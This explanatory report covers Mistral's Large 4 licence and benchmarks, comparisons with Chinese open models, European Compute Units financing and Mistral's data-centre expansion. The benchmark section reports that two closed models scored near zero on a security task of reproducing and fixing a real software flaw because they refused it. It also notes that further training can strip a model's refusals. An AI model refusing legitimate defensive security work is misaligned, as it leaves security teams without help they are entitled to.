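Mistral (2025) released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so any cloud company could host it and sell access. For Large 4, Mistral wrote its own terms, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which Cornelißen describes as an adapted MIT licence. Most users may run, change, train and share the model freely, including commercially, but a company that sells "Model as a Service", directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

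Under the licence, a company sells Model as a Service if it lets others reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and gives them meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. The hospital can run Large 4 for its own staff, and a software firm can sell the hospital a letter-writing program that includes Large 4. But Scaleway needs Mistral's agreement to offer Large 4 to the hospital the way it offers GLM-5.2. The licence doesn't specify how freely a program's users can write their own prompts before they have "meaningful control". Cornelißen advises developers of such products to ask Mistral first.

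Because of this exception, Maier calls Large 4 "open weights" rather than strictly open source. Maier considers the restriction a reasonable business choice. Training the model was expensive for Mistral, and without the restriction a rival host could undercut it on its own model as soon as it was released.

Few customers can house eight B300s, so most will depend on a host, and Mistral decides who may host Large 4. It has approved some hosts, and the model is available through Microsoft Foundry, Nvidia and OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts. All three are American. If Mistral raised its prices or withdrew Large 4, a hospital without its own hardware would have to find another host that Mistral had licensed. With GLM-5.2, it could use any host that had the weights. The Chinese model therefore gives European customers a freer choice of host than the French one does,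 and Mistral itself relied on that freedom when it began hosting GLM-5.2.

### How the models compare

Most of the independent scores come from Artificial Analysis, which replaced its Intelligence Index with a harder version at the end of October. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the older version, and the table shows results on the new one. Artificial Analysis (2026) published most of those results on 27 October, and Cornelißen gave the figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Large 4 two days later.

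| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, US | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Promised for early November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 32 |
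| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | Open | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Open | 26 |

Large 4 scores six points below GLM-5.3, the successor that Mistral recommends in place of GLM-5.2, while GLM-5.3 scores 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5. On this evidence, a company gives up much more ability by insisting on weights it can download than by choosing Large 4 over the best Chinese open models. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader also widened with the new index, from 3 points on the previous version to 12 when the new one came out on 27 October with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although nobody could download its weights yet.

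The ranking was similar at the preview. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Large 4 scored 38 on the index then in use, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It scored highest among models from outside the United States and China.

Large 4 does better on cost. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $2.06 on each task in its index with Large 4 and $5.01 with GLM-5.3, according to Cornelißen, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only $0.60. When Mistral previewed the model, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called its running cost its biggest fault. By the time the weights came out, Mistral had roughly halved the price, to $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Large 4 is also fast, at 161 tokens per second.

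### What Mistral claims for Large 4

Mistral gave a more flattering account at the release, calling Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding" and crediting three more weeks of training since the preview. Some of its evidence is sound. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, against 40% for GLM-5.3. On an index of coding agents, the two were effectively tied at 48%, but Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens. A developer who pays by the token would care more about that saving than about a one-point lead.

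The claim to lead on FrontierCode 2.0 is weaker. This test measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Mistral's chart puts Large 4 first among open models with 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 19.3%. But the DeepSeek model scored 28% when Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own agent software and the model's highest effort setting. Those choices may account for the difference, but a lead of 0.4 points is too small to rely on when a rival's score differs by nearly nine points between set-ups.

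Mistral also says the model leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security. But its own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests how well models find and repair software flaws, shows Large 4 at 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. The claim has better support in one part of that index, which requires a model to reproduce and then fix a real flaw. In the preview, Large 4 scored 82% on this part, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. As Maier points out, the result therefore partly measures willingness to do the task, though that willingness is useful to a security team that must prove a flaw exists before it is allowed to shut down a server.

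The only direct comparison between Large 4 and GLM-5.2 also comes from Mistral. Professional annotators from Surge AI, a data company, rated answers to coding problems from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The preview of Large 4 averaged 3.74, GLM-5.2 averaged 3.40 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.22. The blind ratings make the comparison more credible, but it covered only coding, which Mistral had made a priority. A hospital would learn little from it about how well the models write letters.

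Most of these comparisons don't matter to a buyer who won't use a Chinese model. Mistral claims that Large 4 significantly outperforms any other open-weight model from the United States or Europe, and Downing's report is consistent with that.

### A copy that nobody can take back

A European company that replaces an American closed model with GLM-5.2 still relies on a foreign lab, and this one answers to the Chinese government. Critics of Mistral's decision to host GLM-5.2 can fairly ask what Europe has gained.

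The usual argument for hosting open models is that nobody can recall a downloaded model. If Anthropic or OpenAI closed a customer's account, or the US government ordered them to, the customer would lose the model that day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral has this fear in mind when it sells Large 4 to businesses. The argument applies just as well to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Neither Z.ai, its developer, nor the Chinese government can stop a copy that is running in France, and the MIT licence gives Z.ai no way to revoke permission to use it.

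This is correct, and for some users it settles the matter. A hospital that is happy with how GLM-5.2 summarises its letters could keep using the same file for years.

This permanence is a problem when a model turns out to be dangerous. After the preview, Mistral observed that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. People who run their own copy will get the tighter safeguards only if they install a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, compared with 87% for GLM-5.3. But Maier notes that further training can remove a model's refusals, and these figures don't measure how easily that can be done.

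### The need for the next version

A permanent copy is much less valuable to users who need a model that keeps up with others. GLM-5.1 scored 40 on the old index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, and GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August on a slightly revised version. A company that had stayed with GLM-5.2 would have been nine points behind Z.ai's latest model within about two months. A bank whose software is attacked by people using newer models can't stay that far behind for many months, so it depends on Z.ai to keep making better models and publishing them.

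Z.ai has no obligation to do either. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* listed the model as proprietary at its release in August, and by 27 October Artificial Analysis counted its weights as released. The wait was short, but longer than the three days for GLM-5.2. Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service before publishing the weights. If Chinese labs lengthen these delays, customers who want the newest model will have to send their data to its developer or do without the model. Labs can also change the licence from one version to the next, as Mistral did between Large 3 and Large 4.

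The United States has some influence over the supply as well. Chinese labs have trained models in data centres abroad, where they rent Nvidia chips that they can't legally import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

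In January 2025 the US Commerce Department had already put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, saying its research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the accusation. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods or technology that fall under US export controls, and the department normally refuses to grant one. The listing does not forbid a French company to download a file that Z.ai has published. The November rule shouldn't prevent Mistral from hosting the model either, since the computing power goes to Mistral's customers and not to Z.ai.

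It is hard to say how much the November rule will slow Z.ai. The Beijing city government, which is promoting a local company and so is not neutral, attributes GLM-5.2 to clever engineering and not to "brute-force scaling". That would suggest the company can manage with fewer chips, though it would presumably use more if it could get them.

The charge that Europe is swapping one dependence for another therefore slightly understates the problem. A European company that relies on future Chinese models depends on Chinese labs to publish them and on American officials to let those labs get enough chips. It can keep using the models it already has, whatever either government does, but it can't count on getting new ones and has no say in the decisions that determine whether there will be any.

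Large 4 is useful as insurance in case Chinese releases slow down or stop. European companies would still have Mistral, which can train a trillion-parameter model, and the prospect of better models would matter more to them than Large 4's six-point deficit. All open models might then fall further behind the closed American ones, but this would be a serious loss only for customers who need the strongest models. The insurance is incomplete because Mistral also trains on Nvidia chips. It can buy them legally, but it will need a great many for each successor to Large 4.

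## European Compute Units: selling capacity before it is built

Mistral borrows part of the money for its chips and data centres, and lenders want evidence that customers will pay to use them. Mistral hopes to provide that evidence by selling European Compute Units (ECUs) to large companies years before the capacity is ready.

### From a signature to a working server

A large insurer might expect to need much more computing power for AI by 2028 and fear a shortage. It could sign a contract to spend an agreed amount with Mistral over several years. Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, told European Business Magazine that partners commit for around five years with no early exit, according to The Next Web.

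Mistral can then show lenders this contract and those of the other companies in its anchor group. A bank that finances a data centre compares the loan repayments with the income it can count on. Because the insurer can't leave early, the bank can count all five years of the insurer's payments. If the insurer could leave after a year, a cautious bank would count only one. With the longer commitment, Mistral should be able to borrow more, or at a lower rate, to pay for chips and data centres.

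Once the capacity opens, the insurer's commitment gives it access. Mistral AI lets participants spread their use across the products on Mistral Compute "as their needs evolve". TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) lists inference, training and adapting models as possible uses. The insurer might start by renting GPUs to train a fraud detection model, and later pay Mistral to run it. The amount it will spend is fixed, but it can decide later how to use the capacity, which is useful because few companies can predict in 2026 how they will use AI in 2030.

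In July 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, was considering a loan of about €1 billion towards a €3 billion Mistral project to install GPUs in France and Sweden. The bank's project summary, *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), attributes Europe's underinvestment to high upfront costs, uncertain demand and uncertainty about how long the equipment will keep its economic value. ECUs address the uncertainty about demand, at least for five years, but they don't make the chips keep their value for longer.

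Mistral also raised €3 billion from investors in September, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026). This helps Mistral borrow too, because shareholders lose their money before lenders do if the company fails.

### How far the comparison with electricity goes

VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030* likens ECUs to power purchase agreements. In these agreements, a company promises to buy the output of a wind or solar farm at an agreed price for perhaps ten or fifteen years, often before the farm is built. The developer uses that promise to get a bank loan to build the farm.

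The financing works in much the same way, but computing capacity becomes outdated, whereas a kilowatt-hour from an old wind farm is as useful as one from a new farm. A GPU bought in 2027 will still do the same calculations in 2031, but by then newer chips will probably do many more with the same electricity, and the insurer's competitors may be renting them.

Electricity is also easier to resell. A factory that closes a production line can often sell its surplus power on the wholesale market and recover part of the cost. There is no such market for ECUs, and Mistral hasn't published whether an insurer that overestimated its needs could transfer some of its capacity to another company.

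The timing of payment may differ as well. The buyer in a power purchase agreement usually pays only for electricity the farm delivers, so a delay hurts the developer first. The Next Web describes ECU customers as committing money now, which could mean they pay in advance or only promise to pay later.

### A rough value for a megawatt

Mistral hasn't published the price of an ECU either, but its forecast for a site in Sweden suggests the scale. It reportedly expects more than €2 billion of revenue over five years from 23 megawatts (MW) there. That is about €87 million per megawatt (€2 billion ÷ 23), or €17 million a year.

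This figure is useful only for judging scale, because it is a forecast of what one whole site will earn, not an ECU price. Those earnings may include managed services that sell for much more than bare servers, and ECU customers may get a discount for committing early.

At that rate, customers would have to spend €3.5 billion a year, or about €17 billion over five years, to fill the 200 MW that Mistral wants by the end of 2027. Mistral's contracts totalled €1.4 billion in September 2025, about half of it from within the EU, according to The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe’s best AI hope* (2025). If all of that had gone to capacity, it would have paid for about 16 MW for five years. Mistral has signed many more customers since, and it will use some of the new machines itself. Even so, either the anchor group's commitments are very large or Mistral needs a lot of other demand.

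The Swedish figure also suggests why the contracts last about five years. Mensch puts the investment needed for 1 gigawatt at around $50 billion over five years, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. That is roughly €43 million per megawatt. Revenue of €87 million would cover this twice, leaving half for electricity, staff, interest and any profit. If the average price of computing were half what Mistral expects, revenue would barely cover the investment. A five-year contract at a fixed price would shift that risk from Mistral and its lenders to the customers.

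### Who loses if something goes wrong

Delay is the most obvious risk, since Mistral has to build about five times its present capacity near Paris by the end of 2027. If the insurer expects machines in early 2028 and they arrive a year late, the insurer will have to postpone its plans or rent elsewhere, perhaps at a high price. Contracts for unbuilt infrastructure often include compensation for delay and a deadline after which the customer may leave. Mistral hasn't said publicly whether ECU contracts include either, or whether "no early exit" applies even when Mistral is late.

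Mistral's standard commercial terms would be a poor substitute because they cap liability at the past year's payments. An insurer that paid nothing until the machines were running could therefore recover nothing for the delay. The anchor customers are large companies and have presumably negotiated better terms.

How long the insurer can use the machines also depends on when the five-year term starts. It gets the full five years if the term starts at delivery, but only about three and a half if the term starts in August 2026 and the machines arrive at the end of 2027.

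It is harder to say who bears the risk of falling prices, because Mistral has not published what an ECU measures. Suppose the insurer commits to 1 MW at the Swedish rate, €87 million over five years, and the market price of the same computing falls by 20% a year. Renting one year at a time would have cost about €58 million, a third less. If a shortage pushed prices up instead, the insurer would pay less than the market price and would have machines when other companies couldn't get any. Both outcomes assume that the contract fixes the price and the quantity, which an ECU might not do.

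| What the insurer commits to | If computing gets cheaper | If much better chips come out |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of money, spent at Mistral's current prices | It gets more computing for the same money | It can probably switch to them |
| Hours on a named chip at a fixed price | It overpays, and Mistral's income is safe | It keeps the old chips |
| A share of a data centre's power at a fixed price | It overpays, and Mistral's income is safe | It depends on who pays to replace the chips |

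A commitment to spend a fixed sum would suit customers best and would still give lenders a predictable income. But Mistral would then have to deliver more computing each year for the same payment, which would be expensive if it had filled its data centres with chips bought at 2027 prices. Mistral's promise of flexibility covers the range of products but does not specify which generation of chips a customer will get.

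After five years, Mistral and its lenders again bear the risk that the hardware is obsolete. A customer deciding in 2032 whether to renew will compare Mistral's old chips with whatever is then on sale, so lenders will probably want most of their money back before the first contract ends.

Either side can default. If an anchor customer stops paying, Mistral has to find another tenant for that customer's share, though large companies in different industries are unlikely to get into trouble at the same time. If Mistral fails, secured lenders would probably have first claim on the chips, and customers that had paid in advance would wait with the other creditors. The insurer would want a clause obliging anyone who takes over the machines to honour its ECUs. The clause also matters for sovereignty, because the lenders might sell the data centre to a foreign operator.

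Customers who don't hold European Compute Units (ECUs) face a smaller risk. If ECU holders get priority on the new machines, a hospital that pays Mistral by the token could still have to wait for capacity.

### What the five companies have signed

The Next Web, citing the news site Sifted for the group's membership, reports that all five companies have signed multi-year commitments to buy capacity. It also notes that Mistral has not published the capacity, price or delivery date of any ECU. Mistral's own announcement does not list the group's members, and the four chief executives who provided statements gave no amounts and did not mention ECUs by name.

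| Company | Its chief executive's statement in August | Other ties to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Mistral is giving businesses confidence to build their most important work on its capacity | Large shareholder; uses its models |
| Amadeus | Businesses need confidence to make "long-horizon commitments at scale", which Mistral's building plans support | None obvious |
| Caisse des Dépôts | Mistral Compute gives Europe a cloud that can compete worldwide | Buys its products through another contract |
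| CMA CGM | Thousands of its employees already use Mistral's technology | Customer since at least 2025 |
| Capgemini | No statement | Deploys its models for clients |

On this evidence, all four endorsed Mistral, but only Amadeus came close to describing the kind of contract ECUs involve. Rodolphe Saadé, CMA CGM's chief executive, didn't mention computing capacity. Cloud Summit's *ASML's historic €1.3 billion bet on European AI sovereignty* puts an earlier CMA CGM commitment to Mistral at €100 million. It is unclear whether the ECU commitment is new money or partly an extension of that partnership.

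Capgemini's role is the hardest to establish. The Next Web reports that Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, appears in the announcement, but the text on Mistral's page contains nothing from Ezzat. VentureBeat and TechCentral.ie both list Capgemini as a participant, so it has probably made a commitment. But the lists are not perfectly reliable, as TechCentral.ie also includes Factory, perhaps because Factory's chief executive praised Mistral's hosting of open models in the same announcement.

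Capgemini is an unusual customer because it also sells Mistral's technology. On its partnership page, *Redefining what’s possible with generative AI*, it offers to deploy Mistral's models for its clients. It might therefore buy ECUs for their projects and pass on part of the cost.

Capgemini isn't relying on Mistral alone. It belongs to AION, a consortium with Orange, Scaleway and others that is bidding to build a large AI computing centre in France under an EU programme, according to EDF, another member. In February 2026 Ezzat called full European technological sovereignty unrealistic and argued for using American cloud infrastructure while Europeans control the data, operations and regulation, as Republic World's *Capgemini CEO Dismisses Calls For Full European Tech Autonomy* reports. A commitment to Mistral fits that view if Mistral is one of several suppliers.

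Caisse des Dépôts has a well-documented agreement with Mistral, but it predates ECUs. In February, the French IT company Sopra Steria (2026) announced that it and the British IT company Computacenter had won a contract worth up to €140 million over four years to supply the Caisse des Dépôts group with AI services and computing power. In May, Caisse des Dépôts (2026) said the group would use this contract to buy AI services, expert help and computing power from Mistral, starting with nearly 40,000 licences. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* called it the main publicly priced contract for Mistral's products in France.

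Its terms are almost the opposite of those Lacroix described for ECUs. BOAMP's *Accord-cadre pour la mise à disposition de solutions d’IA* (2025), the tender notice in France's official bulletin, gives the GPU part of the contract an estimated value of €30 million, a maximum of €60 million and no minimum. The contract lasts two years, with two possible one-year extensions that the supplier can't refuse. Caisse des Dépôts can choose to order no GPU capacity at all, while the supplier has to stand ready for up to four years, so a bank could hardly lend against the contract. Even the maximum, spread over four years, would pay for less than 1 MW at the Swedish rate.

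A five-year commitment with no exit would not fit within a four-year contract, so Caisse des Dépôts presumably made its ECU commitment separately. As a public body, it normally has to put large purchases out to tender. An exception could apply, or another company in the group could be the buyer, but Mistral didn't explain the arrangement in its announcement.

### Buyers with more than one reason to buy

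ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 for an 11% stake, according to Columbia Gorge News. OODA Loop's *ASML and Mistral agree €1.3bn blockbuster European AI deal* notes that ASML became Mistral's biggest shareholder as a result. The investment made up most of a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The Next Web argues that an order from an investor is weaker evidence about the open market than an order from a customer with no stake in the company.

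ASML has little to gain directly from overpaying Mistral for capacity. If it paid €10 million more than the capacity was worth, its 11% stake would give it back only about €1.1 million. It could gain much more if signing the contract helped Mistral persuade lenders and other investors. If Mistral's value then rose by 10% from €11.7 billion, ASML's stake would gain nearly €130 million. ASML also makes the machines that produce advanced chips, so it benefits a little whenever anyone builds a data centre.

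Caisse des Dépôts also wants to support French technology companies. Its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, said in May that this had become an essential mission, and that purchasing, especially by public bodies, should serve it. An institution that buys partly for this reason may accept a price or a risk that other customers would refuse. The Caisse des Dépôts group includes Bpifrance, a public investment bank that has discussed building a large data centre campus with Mistral. The Star reports that President Emmanuel Macron has also directly urged leading French companies to work with Mistral.

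Mistral still has good reason to start with buyers like these. It is new to renting out computing capacity, so buyers who don't know the company have little basis for judging a five-year promise. ASML knows Mistral better than most and has a use for the capacity. One of ASML's representatives said in May that a solution built with Mistral's models ran 120 times faster than the existing one with similar accuracy, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. Caisse des Dépôts expects up to 100,000 people in its group to use generative AI under its existing contract.

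Lenders also care much more about whether a customer will pay than why it signed. ASML and a French state institution are about as safe as any debtor. If their orders help pay for the first data centres, later customers can inspect a working service before they commit.

This makes the anchor group a sound basis for borrowing, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary companies will want a gigawatt of Mistral's capacity. The evidence from other customers is mixed. Microsoft agreed in July to buy capacity from Mistral without taking a stake. Airbus wanted European infrastructure and develops AI tools with Mistral, but in the same month it signed a multi-year agreement with Scaleway for the cloud infrastructure to support those tools, Marchandon and Lo Nostro report in *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push*.

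Price may deter others. Capgemini's chief operating officer, Karine Brunet, said that European alternatives to American clouds can cost up to 40% more, according to Stockopedia. She was referring to European clouds in general, and Mistral's price may be lower, but a company with no stake in Mistral and no public mission will compare Mistral's price with American ones before it signs a five-year contract.

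Mistral is still looking for such companies. On its product page, *The frontier AI cloud*, it invites customers to reserve computing capacity in Europe for long-term growth. A commitment from a bank or a carmaker that neither owns part of Mistral nor sells its technology would be better evidence of demand than ASML's, particularly if Mistral published how many megawatts the commitment covered.

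## From one data centre near Paris to one gigawatt

Most of Mistral's own computing power is in Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 kilometres south of Paris. The site should reach 44 megawatts (MW) with the chips Mistral financed in March 2026. Two smaller sites, one near Paris and one in Sweden, should add about 33 MW. Mistral wants 200 MW across Europe by the end of 2027, so it still has to find about 123 MW. It wants up to 1 gigawatt (GW) by 2030, which would require up to 800 MW more.

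### The site at Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral announced the project in February 2025, and a month later its two partners set out the plan in AIwire's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deploy High-Density AI Supercomputer in France* (2025). Eclairion, a French specialist in modular data centres, would house the machines at a site with 40 MW of power and room to grow beyond 100 MW. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Oxford, would supply a cluster that could grow beyond 18,000 GPUs. The partners expected the first part to be working by summer 2025. This was ambitious but plausible, because the site was already connected to the French grid.

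Mistral is a tenant there. Eclairion operates the campus and designed its modules for racks (cabinets of servers) that draw 30 to 200 kilowatts each, according to Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*. A 200-kilowatt rack uses about as much electricity as 150 homes, and many older data centres couldn't cool one.

The work took longer than the partners had planned. According to Mistral AI's timeline, the first racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips arrived in July 2025 but did not begin production work until February 2026. By then Mistral had brought in another partner. According to a September 2025 DatacenterDynamics article reposted by BeBeez, Mistral was working with Eclairion and Scaleway to bring the first 18,000 GB200s online.

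It is less clear whether Fluidstack is still involved at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, writes that Fluidstack "was to" take part, which suggests that it no longer does, but doesn't report that it left. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had dropped out of a $10 billion AI project in France, reportedly because it preferred to invest in the United States. Laurent explains that this was Fluidstack's own project, at Bosquel in northern France. Mistral now seems to do much of the technical work itself. In May, according to VentureBeat, Lacroix described staff "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" to get the machines up to speed.

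### A loan that depends on one project

On 30 March 2026 Mistral announced a loan of $830 million (€722 million) for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the generation after the GB200. That is about $60,000 per chip. The lenders were five French banks (Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, La Banque Postale and Natixis), Britain's HSBC and Japan's MUFG. Bpifrance and La Banque Postale are publicly owned.

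The law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks, describes the deal as the first "limited recourse" financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. In a limited-recourse loan, the bank relies mainly on a single project for repayment, whereas an ordinary company loan lets it claim against everything the borrower owns. The parent company usually puts the equipment and the customer contracts into a separate company, which takes out the loan and repays it from the project's earnings. If the project fails, the banks can take the equipment and the contracts, but they can claim against the parent only for what it has specifically guaranteed, which might be finishing the building work or covering a limited shortfall.

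Suppose the $830 million is due in five equal yearly payments, and the project stops paying after two years. The banks are still owed about $500 million. If the used chips sell for $300 million, the banks lose $200 million, minus anything Mistral guaranteed. Mistral loses the machines but not the rest of its business. The real terms aren't public, so this example shows only who carries the risk.

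Banks that take this risk want to know who will pay for the computing, for how long, and how much the chips would sell for second-hand. European Compute Units (ECUs) provide committed customers but no assurance about resale prices.

The protection for Mistral is probably weaker than the label suggests. According to Linklaters, the chips will train Mistral's models as well as serve customers. If so, Mistral is one of the project's main customers, and a crisis at Mistral would also reduce the project's income. The banks will have wanted reassurance about that risk, and Mistral may have had to provide substantial guarantees.

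The loan still sets a useful precedent, because Mistral can propose the same structure for the next site and other banks can see that seven of their peers accepted it. Some of the GB300s arrived in December 2025, before the loan was complete, so Mistral presumably paid for those another way at first.

### How much of the site is running

In June 2026 NVIDIA described Mistral's first deployment, with 18,000 GB200s, as operational. But two weeks before the end of the second quarter, when the new chips were due to start work, NVIDIA also wrote that Mistral "is building" a 44 MW data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

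Other evidence from that spring suggests the machines were still being installed. In May, StorageReview's *VAST Data Powers Mistral Compute AI Factories on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* described a large group of GB300 systems that Mistral "will operate", with storage software from the American company VAST Data. Mistral now lists the GB300 among the chips on its cloud, so at least some of them are probably in use. However, Mistral's timeline ends in March 2026 and doesn't record the site reaching full power. The evidence suggests that the site is running at some level up to 44 MW.

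Mistral's 44 MW facility south of Paris and its 40 MW cluster at an Eclairion site are almost certainly the same place. The Next Web lists them separately, calling the cluster "other iron in the ground", and adding them would give 84 MW. But Eclairion's 40 MW site is the one at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and Linklaters writes that the loan brings Mistral's total powered capacity to 44 MW, which would be impossible if Mistral already had 40 MW somewhere else.

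The number of chips is also hard to reconcile with 44 MW. If all 18,000 GB200s and 13,800 GB300s are on the site, each has about 1.4 kilowatts (44 MW ÷ 31,800). A GB300 can draw roughly that much at full load, not counting the processors and networking around it. Perhaps some of the older chips are elsewhere, or the machines rarely all run at full load at once. Laurent points out that Mistral hasn't said what share of the 44 MW the new chips will use.

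Laurent says the 44 MW is IT power, meaning electricity for the computers but not the cooling. Epoch AI's November estimate for Amazon's New Carlisle site in the United States is 1,037 MW on the same measure, about 24 times as much. Mistral's target for the end of 2027 would be about a fifth of that site's power.

### Les Ulis and Borlänge

The second French site is at Les Ulis, in the same department, Essonne, as Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) lists it at 10 MW, all for inference, with a planned opening in the third quarter of 2026. On the same day in May, Digital Realty (2026), an American data centre company, announced that it would host a 10 MW cluster for Mistral at its Paris South campus. The two announcements match so closely that they must describe the same machines. Mistral hasn't confirmed that the site opened on time.

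A separate site for inference makes sense because training occupies thousands of chips for weeks on a single job, while many customers using inference need answers within seconds. A hospital's requests are less likely to wait if they don't share machines with the training of Mistral's next model. Mistral also says Les Ulis will give it "direct control over capacity", although Digital Realty will run the building and Mistral will control the chips.

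The third site is in Borlänge, in central Sweden, and is Mistral's first outside France. In February 2026, Mistral and the Swedish company EcoDataCenter (2026) announced a €1.2 billion investment there. EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the data centre, and Mistral will fill it with Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300. They expect to open it in 2027.

The announcement gave no figure for power, but later reports put Mistral's share at 23 MW, a small part of the campus. EcoDataCenter is building on the 20-hectare site of a former paper mill in Borlänge and plans 250 MW in the first phase and perhaps 600 MW eventually, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). Mistral is leasing space there and has no announced claim on the rest. But if EcoDataCenter hasn't promised the rest to others, Borlänge is one of the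 few places where Mistral could add a lot of capacity without developing a new site.

### The campus with MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia

By far the largest project involving Mistral is a campus of up to 1.4 GW at Fouju, south-east of Paris. In May 2025, Mistral, Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Emirati investment fund MGX announced a joint venture for it. École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) describes a campus for every stage of AI work, from training to applications in healthcare, energy and finance, with facilities for experiments alongside the data centres.

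More than a year later, the campus was still a plan. In March 2026, Euronews (2026) cited French reports that it would be ready before 2030. In August, The Next Web wrote only that the partners "have discussed" it, with a possible start in 2028. In October, Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026) reported that court challenges were blocking the project. This is an opinion piece against the challengers, so it may exaggerate the delay. Even so, a lawsuit makes lenders cautious, and a delay of a year or two would leave little of the campus working by 2030.

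It is also unclear whether the campus counts towards Mistral's gigawatt. At 1.4 GW, it would exceed the whole target by itself, so Mistral evidently doesn't count all of it. NVIDIA mentions the campus separately from Mistral's 200 MW roadmap. Mistral has promised ECU customers access to infrastructure that Mistral builds, whereas four partners would share the campus. Mistral could still rent part of it. A quarter of the campus, or 350 MW, would cover more than a third of the 2030 target, so counting that share would substantially reduce how much Mistral has to build elsewhere.

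### What exists and what doesn't

| Site or step | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 | Counts towards 200 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, first GB200 chips | Part of 44 MW | Running | Yes |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, GB300 chips | Rest of 44 MW | Financed; due by June 2026, full operation unconfirmed | Yes |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Contracted; due by September 2026, opening unconfirmed | Almost certainly |
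| Borlänge | 23 MW (reported) | Contracted; due in 2027 | Almost certainly |
| Further sites for the 2027 target | 123 MW | Planned, no location announced | Yes |
| Growth from 2028 to 2030 | 800 MW | Planned, no location announced | No, only towards 1 GW |
| Fouju campus | Up to 1.4 GW | Planned, shared with partners | No; its role in the 1 GW is unclear |

The first four rows add up to 77 MW, which is 39% of the 200 MW target for 2027 and 8% of the 1 GW target for 2030. Linklaters ties Bruyères-le-Châtel directly to the 2027 target. The other two sites are part of the programme in France and Sweden that VentureBeat describes as leading to both targets. Mistral may also have signed leases that it hasn't announced.

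Some of the missing 123 MW might come from enlarging sites that Mistral already uses. If Eclairion expanded Bruyères-le-Châtel to 100 MW, as it planned in 2025, and Mistral rented all of it, that would add 56 MW. Another 67 MW at Borlänge would bring the total to the 200 MW target. This is only one possible route, but it means Mistral could reach 200 MW using only publicly known sites. To reach 1 GW, Mistral would need either Fouju or several new sites, each bigger than any it has today.

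### What a megawatt costs

At €1.2 billion for 23 MW, the Swedish project costs roughly €52 million per megawatt. Mensch's estimate of $50 billion for a gigawatt is lower, at about €43 million per megawatt.

| Step | Capacity added | At the Swedish rate | At Mensch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 44 MW to 200 MW | 156 MW | €8 billion | €7 billion |
| From 200 MW to 1 GW | 800 MW | €42 billion | €34 billion |
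| Total | 956 MW | €50 billion | €41 billion |

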